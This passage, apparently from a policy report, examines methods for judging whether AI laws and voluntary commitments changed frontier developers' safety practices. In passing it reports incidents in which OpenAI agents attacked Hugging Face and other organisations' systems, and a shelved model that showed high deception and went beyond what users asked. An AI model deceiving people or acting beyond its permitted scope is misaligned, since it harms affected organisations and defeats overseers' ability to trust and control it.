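Of the roughly two million model cards, 1,012 mentioned the Act, but that count doesn't measure compliance. Most repositories probably have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, and the Act doesn't require owners to mention it by name. The number of models its documentation duties cover is also unknown, as the number of covered employers was in New York. If the duties covered one model in a thousand, and every mention came from a covered model, about half of the covered models would mention the Act. If they covered one in twenty, only 1% would. Even with a complete list of covered models, mentions wouldn't show which ones complied, since an owner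 could document a model thoroughly without naming the law, or name it without meeting its duties.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that rare mentions of the Act don't imply non-compliance, but call for "immediate action" to close the gap between what people publish and what they document. The study shows that people publishing on the site rarely name the Act, and that a buyer who finds a compliance claim there will seldom be able to check it, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. A better test of conduct would compare documentation from before and after August 2025 for models that the Act clearly covers, whether or not the documentation names the law.

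### Looking for changed practice at large developers

The clearest changes at large developers are in the documents they publish and send to the AI Office. Most of the evidence about what they do in practice is still statements. For example, the Commission says its dialogues improved developers' practices, but this claim is hard to weigh because the Commission is assessing its own work.

The withdrawal of a model is stronger evidence. In a discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 wrote that they had deprecated both models, which normally means ending support for them. Their stated reasons were to tidy up their range and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act. Companies rarely act and name the law as a reason. But these were old models that the company might soon have retired anyway, and their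 developer, Stability AI, is not one of the companies that train the most capable models.

Companies have also kept products out of Europe, but not always because of the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It would be a mistake to count that decision as an effect of the AI Act, because the Act had not yet entered into force and Meta's main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data, which an older law governs.

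No comparable case is publicly known in which a frontier developer withheld or delayed a model in Europe mainly because of the Act's general-purpose duties. An investigator could look for one by comparing when each model became available in Europe and elsewhere. Simultaneous releases wouldn't prove that the law had no effect, because a developer might find it simpler to make the changes Europe requires for every customer and release the model everywhere on the same day. The Commission could have made the comparison easier, but in September it declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, as Cornelißen reported.

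The most useful evidence may be in the replies the Commission is now assessing, since it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices. Those answers would still be the companies' own accounts. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power developers use and what their tests find. If the AI Office used its power to evaluate one of the models involved in the summer's incidents, it could compare the company's account with how the model behaves.

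## Working out what would have happened without the law

Even if the AI Office confirmed every change that OpenAI and Anthropic say they have made to their safety practices, it wouldn't know whether the AI Act caused those changes. Both companies had other reasons to act after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, so researchers look for something similar that they can observe. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the untreated group is a good substitute. But legislatures don't choose at random which developers a law will cover, so researchers have to use weaker designs.

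| Design | Substitute for the world without the law | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The same companies before the law | No other important change at the time |
| Interrupted time series | The companies' earlier trend, continued | Many measurements before and after the law |
| Difference-in-differences | The change at companies outside the law | Two groups that would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
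| Regression discontinuity | Companies just outside a legal threshold | Many companies near the threshold that didn't choose their side of it |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of companies outside the law | A long record from before the law |
| Process tracing | Rival explanations of one company's decision | Access to documents and witnesses |

### Comparing companies with their own past

An *interrupted time series* extends the trend from before a law past the law's date and estimates the law's effect as the departure from that trend. Suppose developers commissioned 10, 12, 14 and 16 outside safety tests in the four quarters before a law, and 18 and 20 in the two quarters after it. The estimated effect is zero, because the number was already growing by two a quarter and kept growing at that rate. If we compared only the averages before and after the law, 13 and 19, we would attribute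 six extra tests a quarter to it.

This design needs enough measurements to establish a trend, and frontier developers provide few. Each releases major models only a few times a year and may revise its safety framework only once a year. The comparison of framework revisions before and after SB 53 included only eight revisions across several companies.

Researchers had far more data on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used records of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new apps entered the store in the following quarters.

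These losses matter because they included potentially successful apps as well as junk. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, and that European apps became less intrusive. A study of only the surviving apps would have found the benefit but missed much of the harm. Researchers studying AI laws could make the same mistake if they examined only the models that companies released.

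The apps study is convincing partly because the change was so large and came so soon after the law took effect. But other events in the same months could also have caused it. For instance, if Google had removed neglected apps from its store that summer, the exits would have looked much the same.

### An index that changed its yardstick

A before-and-after comparison also fails if the measure changes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The EU AI Act entered into force between the second and third editions. Because the index also changed between those editions, the drop of about 17 points doesn't show that the Act made developers less transparent.

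However, the indicators had changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes 55 of the 100 as completely new and nine as unchanged. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) told readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

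The set of companies and the way of collecting information also changed. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for the researchers. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on another six themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI received scores for the first time.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is easier to interpret because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators and scoring thresholds as the first edition. But the researchers changed how they gathered information, from relying on what companies had already published in 2023 to asking companies for reports in 2024. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This made them more transparent, but much of the gain came from the researchers' requests.

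Some comparisons between years are still useful even though the indicators changed. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, while Amazon's fell by only two. Both companies submitted reports in both years and faced the same new indicators, so Meta probably became less transparent relative to Amazon, unless the new indicators suited Amazon better. Changes in individual disclosures are clearer evidence because they don't depend on how the scoring works. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

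In the 2025 edition, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, including the partial signatory xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues don't attribute this gap to the code, because it came out midway through their work. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap would be only about four points, based on the published averages.

### Comparing covered companies with uncovered ones

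*Difference-in-differences* compares how much two groups changed. If a law covers 20 developers and leaves out 20 others, a researcher can count how many in each group have an outside team test their models before release.

| Group | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Uncovered | 35% | 55% | +20 points |

estimated effect = (70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 10 percentage points

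A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 30 points to the law. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 20 points by which uncovered firms improved. This assumes that covered firms would have improved as much without the law, which researchers call the *parallel trends* assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether the groups would have continued to do so without the law.

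The method can greatly underestimate a law's effect if the uncovered firms copy the covered ones. Suppose that without the law, both groups would have improved by 5 points. The law raises the covered firms by another 25. Customers then start to expect outside testing, and the uncovered firms improve by another 15 to keep up. The figures are the same as those in the table, so the estimate is still 10 points. But the law actually raised the covered firms by 25 points and the uncovered firms by 15.

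AI developers are likely to copy one another, because they hire each other's staff and compete for the same customers. The method therefore tends to understate the effect of an AI law that changes the norms of the whole industry. It can also overstate the effect. If the covered firms were larger and already building up their safety teams faster than other firms, they might have improved by 30 points without the law, and its effect would be zero.

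American laws on data breaches suit this design better. Many states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. The states acted at different times, so researchers could compare those with and without a law. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* describes an early version of one study, in which the laws reduced identity theft by only 2% on average between 2002 and 2007.

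That 2% fall is measured against all identity theft, but these laws could prevent only the thefts caused by breaches. Corporate breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, according to *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the published version of the study. A 2% fall overall would therefore be a fall of nearly 6% in the thefts that the laws could have prevented. The published estimate, based on a longer period, was similar, at a 6.1% reduction in identity theft caused by breaches.

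Even this estimate is open to dispute. A national company that has to notify its customers in one state may decide to notify everyone, which is the copying problem again. A notification law may also prompt more victims to report thefts, which would hide part of any reduction in theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of whether these laws work as "far from settled", about two decades after the first ones took effect. Researchers studying AI laws have less to work with, because they lack both the dozens of states to compare and a harm that thousands of people report every year.

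### When there are only a few companies

Suppose a law covers three frontier developers and leaves out three others, and afterwards each covered developer increases its safety testing by more than any uncovered one. A *permutation test* measures how likely this result would be by chance. If the law made no difference, the labels "covered" and "uncovered" are arbitrary, so the researcher tries every way of assigning them to the six developers.

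There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Only one of the 20 arrangements puts the three largest increases in the covered group. The one-sided *p-value*, the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest possible value, no matter how much the covered companies increased their testing. If even one uncovered company had a larger increase than one covered company, the p-value would be at least 0.10.

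| Covered companies | Uncovered companies | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Scientists commonly require a p-value of 0.05 or lower to count a result as evidence of an effect, and a comparison of three against three can reach 0.05 at best. The first row may be closer to the real situation, since in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the tests for SB 53's heavier duties.

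Counting models or test results instead of companies would not solve this, because one company's results can all change together. If 300 test results came from six companies, one chief executive's decision could change 50 of them at once. The statistical test also assumes that any three companies were equally likely to be the ones covered, but frontier AI laws are written to cover the largest.

A high p-value from such a small sample doesn't show that the law failed, because the p-value could be high even if the law had a large effect.

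### Legal thresholds and composite companies

A law with a numerical threshold seems to offer a natural experiment. SB 53 covers a developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 computing operations but not one that stops at 0.9 × 10^26, although the two may otherwise be almost identical. In a *regression discontinuity* design, researchers compare companies just above and just below the threshold. If many companies had ended up near it by accident, the comparison would be almost as good as a randomised trial.

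Few developers are near this threshold, and those that are can choose which side to be on. A company that stays below it to avoid the law may differ in other ways from one that doesn't care. Outsiders often can't tell which side a developer is on. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing they used for the final training of their main model. And a developer just below California's threshold is far above the EU's, which is 10^25, so it is still regulated.

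SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is harder to avoid, because few companies would turn down sales to escape a reporting duty. But a useful comparison would need dozens of frontier developers with revenues close to that figure.

*Synthetic control* suits cases where a law affects only one company or state. The researcher builds a substitute for that company or state from a weighted mix of others. Suppose a new law covers only Tarn, the invented developer, from the start of 2026.

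| Company | Outside tests in 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Firm A | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Firm B | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The mix matches Tarn exactly before the law and then reaches 17 tests in 2026. Tarn ran 20, so the estimated effect is three tests. But a match over two years could easily be luck, so researchers want a long record.

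Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a study that applied a version of this method to the breach laws, using reports of identity theft since 2000. A researcher studying a single state's law can build the mix from states that haven't passed one yet. For a frontier developer, the mix would have to come from similar companies unaffected by California's or the EU's law, and there may not be any. Chinese developers that sell only at home are candidates, but they must follow China's AI rules.

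### When companies choose to take part

Comparing companies that did and didn't sign the EU's code has another weakness. A company that already takes safety seriously has less to lose by signing, so signatories might be more careful than other companies even if the code changed nothing. Researchers call this *self-selection*.

Researchers faced the same problem with Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal gas disaster in India. Members promised to follow codes of conduct that included preventing pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001.

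To deal with self-selection, the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which must influence whether a firm joins without otherwise affecting pollution at the plant being studied. One was the characteristics of the firm's other plants. Suppose two plants are alike, but one belongs to a firm whose other plants give it a reason to join. If the two plants pollute differently, the researchers can attribute the difference to membership, provided the firm's other plants don't affect pollution at this one in some other way, such as by using up the firm's budget for cleaner equipment.

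They found that plants owned by members produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. If this estimate is right, outsiders who took membership as a sign of progress were misled. One possible explanation is that membership protected firms from pressure to do more.

The US government's 33/50 programme shows how much the choice of baseline year can matter. When the Environmental Protection Agency launched the programme in 1991, it invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, but it measured these reductions from 1988. Suppose a company released 100 tonnes in 1988, cut that to 70 before the programme began, and reached 50 by 1995. It would have met the 50% target, but it made 30 tonnes of the cuts before the programme existed and might have made the other 20 without it.

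Researchers disagree about whether programmes like this work. In a review of the debate, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that concluded, "with equal conviction", that they were ineffective or even counterproductive. Several studies on each side looked at 33/50. Researchers with years of pollution records for thousands of plants still disagree this much, so a simple comparison of a dozen AI companies shouldn't persuade anyone.

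### Other causes at the same time

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and California's began five months later, on 1 January 2026. A developer that improved its testing that winter could have been responding to either law or both.

The content of a change can sometimes suggest which law prompted it. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google had added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and that the EU code lists the same risk. This match is stronger evidence of influence from the EU code than from California's law. But it is only a change in a document, and Google's researchers may already have been worried about manipulation.

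Companies also act before a law takes effect. Suppose Tarn runs 10 outside tests a year when a governor signs a law, 16 by the time the law takes effect and 18 a year later. A researcher would find an increase of two tests if she counted from the day the law took effect, and eight if she counted from the signing. Starting earlier captures more of Tarn's preparation for the law, but also more of what Tarn would have done anyway. For SB 53, a researcher could reasonably start in July 2025, when the bill gained its transparency duties, in September, when Newsom signed it, or in January 2026, when it took effect.

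Developers also slow themselves down. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them, and there was a noticeable cluster of delays at frontier developers soon afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slowed its Astra model and paused some internal work | Possible "critical" hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety |
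| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Better security and alignment |

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Seetharaman reported on 1 September that the attack on Hugging Face had also led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks.

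At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

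None of these stated reasons was a law. The order of events also suggests that the new EU fines weren't the main cause of the August slowdown, since the attack and OpenAI's own test results explain it more directly. Days before OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies faced the same EU fines, so the fines alone can't explain why only one of them slowed down then.

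But a company's stated reason may not be its only one. "Critical" is a risk level in OpenAI's framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so ignoring the test results might have been illegal as well as dangerous. Fifteen state attorneys general had also written to the company four days before it announced the slowdown. Companies have reason to present caution as their own choice because they get more credit for it, though when they withdraw a popular product they have reason to blame a regulator instead.

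### Tracing one decision

When there are too few companies for statistics, an investigator can study how one company made one decision. In *process tracing*, she lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. If fear of a law led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, she might find lawyers discussing penalties before the decision. If the company was mainly worried about the model's behaviour, she would expect alarming test results and engineers arguing over them. If the model was not good enough to sell, she might find that its scores had disappointed the product team.

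Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if one predicts it better than the other. Alarming test results would fit either a safety or a legal explanation for a developer's decision, because they would worry its lawyers too.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a law caused one of Tarn's rivals to add a new safety test. She then finds a memo, written before the decision, that recommends the test because of the law. She estimates an 80% chance that such a memo would exist if the law was the cause and a 20% chance if it wasn't.

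probability that the law was the cause = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If the company's lawyers mention the law in most memos, the 20% might be 60%. The same memo would then raise her estimate only from 30% to about 36%. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down shows other people which ones they would have to dispute.

The main difficulty is getting access to evidence inside companies. Companies rarely publish memos about why they delayed a model, and when they let outsiders in, they can limit what the outsiders examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence. If California's case against OpenAI goes to trial, it could make public internal documents that researchers would not have obtained by asking.

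#### What practitioners say about regulation

Interviews are easier to arrange, and researchers have done many. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar problems at companies that build or use AI. In several of the studies, practitioners said they used regulation to win support from their managers, presenting their work as a condition for selling in regulated markets rather than as an optional ethical project.

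This argument worked particularly well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. It also worked with laws that were not yet in force, including the EU AI Act. This testimony is valuable because it describes how a law could change a company's work without any fines. For example, a safety team might use the prospect of a law to get two more engineers, and no published document would record it.

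However, more than 120 of the 161 studies in the same review mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. In some industries with existing privacy and discrimination laws, such as finance and healthcare, researchers found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it properly.

The witnesses also have a limited view. An employee who asked for a larger budget and got it knows which argument she used, but may not know what persuaded the executive who approved it. People whose jobs depend on regulation may also overestimate its influence. In one study in the review, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But ChatGPT came out in between, so their accounts can't show how much of the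 shift was due to new or expected laws.

These studies also provide little evidence about frontier developers. Most concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The researchers stopped collecting studies in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53.

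Interviewers could get more from such witnesses by asking about particular requests and checking the answers against budgets. Suppose a safety team asked for five engineers to do work that SB 53 requires and five for equally important work that it doesn't mention. If managers approved only the first request, the law was probably the reason. The interviewer would then need to find out where the five engineers came from. If managers had moved them from the work the law doesn't mention, the law would have changed what the team did without making it larger.

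## Testing voluntary commitments

A company may obey a law to avoid a penalty. A voluntary commitment has no penalty of its own, so to show that it changed a company's conduct, one has to rule out the simpler explanation that the company promised what it was already doing.

### The White House promises of 2023

The companies that signed in July 2023 made eight promises:

1. Have their own staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming").
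2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people identify AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Report publicly what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about it.

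The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The first group's promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders might never build one. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that these promises didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

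### Turning a promise into a score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the promises into 30 indicators, using the promises' own wording, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each, based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

One indicator is based on the promise to protect model weights, which included "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal them. To earn the point, a company had to show publicly that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services.

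| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Nvidia | It sells related services, but does not clearly say that it uses them itself | 0 |
| Palantir | Not known to develop frontier models, so the promise did not apply | 1 by default |

Anthropic also earned a point for describing how it secures its weights, but none for limiting access to the staff who need it. It therefore scored two out of three (67%) on protecting weights. Across all 30 indicators, it earned 24 points (80%).

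The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. These model-weight figures count Palantir as a zero, but with its default points included, the average is 23% and 10 companies scored zero.

Default points matter more for watermarking, where the average was 92%. Half of the companies received full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models. Leaving out those points and Palantir's lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

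Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time before the team settled the rest. That is only moderate agreement, since two people who each award about half the points at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the promises' vague wording. Meta, for instance, earned the point for "protecting children" through its work with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

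### Secrecy, inaction and the missing baseline

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it, because a detailed description could help a thief, would get the same zero as a company that does nothing to protect them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. They defend their method by pointing out that the companies made high-profile public promises, had spoken in favour of transparency, and had promised these measures partly to increase public trust, one of three stated goals. That is a good argument that the companies should have disclosed more, but it doesn't make a missing document evidence that a company did nothing.

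The method works best for the sixth promise, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. The average score on this promise was 64%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell them. But only five published safety tests that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

But some of those failures may not be broken promises. The researchers judged Microsoft by Phi-4, a small model that was probably not more powerful overall than GPT-4. If it wasn't, Microsoft's July 2023 promise to report on new models did not cover it.

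The scores also have no baseline from before the promises. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release. Some points were clearly given for actions that predate the 2023 promises and so can't be effects of them. Meta earned one for a climate research partnership that the researchers documented with a 2022 source, and Salesforce earned one for joining a child-safety task force, documented with a 2019 source.

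Researchers could partly fix this by applying the same 30 indicators to archived documents from June 2023. OpenAI's 83% would be weak evidence that the promises had an effect if the company had already scored 80% then, but much stronger evidence if it had scored 40%. Researchers could also score similar companies that never signed, to see how much disclosure rose without a promise.

Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. If they are right, the gap reflects how ready the companies were to sign and doesn't measure how much signing changed them.

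### The Seoul frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to test because it has a specific document and a deadline.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one, although xAI's was still a draft. This means that 9 of the 17 companies that started without a framework produced one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs at the deadline in early February 2025.

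This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores are. Outsiders know which companies had a framework beforehand and can see which published one afterwards. Companies might have published frameworks eventually without a deadline, but it is unlikely that several would have independently done so in the same fortnight around it.

The nine new frameworks are still an uncertain measure of the commitments' effect. Some companies may have been preparing for California's SB 1047, which was before the legislature in 2024 and would have required safety protocols, or for the code of practice the EU was drafting that winter. On the other hand, Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, perhaps because the summit was coming, so counting it among the companies that already had one could understate the effect.

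All of this concerns documents, and SaferAI's low scores for the twelve frameworks suggest that companies could have promised much more in them. At Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can't test that promise by checking whether a deadline was met, because they would need to know that a company had a model it couldn't make safe enough, and then see what it did.

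### The case for promises, and against them

Governments can get promises quickly. In May 2023 the White House brought together the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by July it had commitments from seven companies. California's SB 53 took effect two and a half years later. Promises also allow companies to try different safety methods without designing each one to minimise legal risk.

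Promises can also serve as a draft for later law. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) described the companies' promises as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Legislators can see which promises companies manage to keep and which are too vague to check.

The main objection is that a company faces few consequences for breaking a promise. It may lose customers' trust, and it might be sued for misleading them, but only if someone discovers the breach. The White House created no system for monitoring whether companies kept their promises, so companies could judge their own compliance. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information shared beyond what was already public.

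Voluntary commitments also attract the companies most willing to meet them, since careless companies can decline to sign. If the public assumes that signatories have improved, a commitment can reduce the pressure on them to improve, as may have happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

The case for voluntary promises is therefore strongest when a law is likely to follow. In 2023, officials could reasonably say that getting promises immediately was better than waiting for Congress, but more than three years later Congress still hasn't passed a law to replace them. California and the EU did more than Congress to turn the promises into legal duties.

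### How promises became duties

Several of the promises made to the White House and at Seoul have close counterparts in SB 53 and the EU's rules.

| Promise | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must supply one to the AI Office |
| Test models for dangers | The framework must describe the company's tests | Developers of systemic-risk models must test them |
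| Protect model weights | The framework must describe how the company secures them | The same developers must provide adequate cybersecurity |
| Share information about risks | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state | The same developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |

SB 53's draft findings cited the companies' voluntary commitments, so they probably influenced that law. This may be the commitments' largest effect, and a score of each company's conduct in 2024 would not measure it. But companies also gained a say in the law's contents, because legislators began with practices the companies had already accepted.

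Researchers could also test the effect of replacing a voluntary promise with a legal duty by rescoring the signatories on protecting model weights, now that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they do it. If scores rose sharply at the companies the law covers and barely moved at the others, that would suggest that companies had kept quiet under a promise and disclosed more under a law, though it wouldn't show that the weights were any safer.

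### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China did not sign.

Anyone who plans to check the promises in the Paris declaration on AI safety and security later should save a copy now, because its published versions already differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that the declaration "is being updated". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The Dutch version also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian version does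 not.

The declaration sets no deadlines, so a reader has to choose one. A year would be reasonable.

| Promise | What to look for by November 2027 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them | Whether the repository exists and who has added results | No particular signatory has to build it |
| Developers disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Reports on models released since the signing | Many developers already published these |
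| Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Named evaluators and what access they had | A company can decide that evaluation isn't appropriate |
| Developers can shut down models, even during training and internal use | Tests by outsiders | Companies' own statements may be the only evidence |
| Governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government has one | Some may have had one before |

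The repository would be the best evidence of an effect, because the signatories promised to create something new. If it exists in a year and contains comparable results from several companies, the declaration probably helped. The promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only as far as is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep it without changing anything.

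Other passages commit the signatories to almost nothing. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, but they could keep this commitment without doing either. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little where an authority has set or recognised none, or where the law already requires compliance.

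*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for having no means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, but the Seoul promise had no means of enforcement either, and it still seems to have produced documents. The Paris Call's bigger weakness is that most of its promises don't specify what each company will produce and by what date, the two details that made the Seoul promise testable.

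### President Trump's accord with AI companies

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and set up a board committee to review reports from internal and external auditors.

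Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing involving AI. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might have had grounds to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

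These promises are more definite than most of those in the Paris Call. By September 2027, a reader should be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, when the auditor began work and which directors sit on the committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it. A reader can check whether he appointed them and whether they have published anything.

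It will be harder to learn whether the audits are any good. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, which may keep them private. An auditor might find that a company's controls failed to stop its models from breaking into other systems, and the public might never hear of it. Better evidence would be a published summary of what the auditor examined, what it found wrong and what the company then changed.

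A reader would also need to know what each company had in place before it signed. Wang and colleagues recorded that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee by 2024, so a similar committee there in 2027 would not be evidence that the accord had worked. A new committee at another company, with a founding document dated after September 2026, would be better evidence.

The promise of outside audits is surprising because industry opposition had helped to remove mandatory audits from the laws in California and New York. Companies may have changed their minds after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, or they may find audits more acceptable when they can choose the terms and stop without penalty. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps", and Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calling it "a start". A change of mind will look more likely if these companies support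 a bill that makes the audits compulsory, while a preference for audits on their own terms will look more likely if they cite the accord to oppose one.

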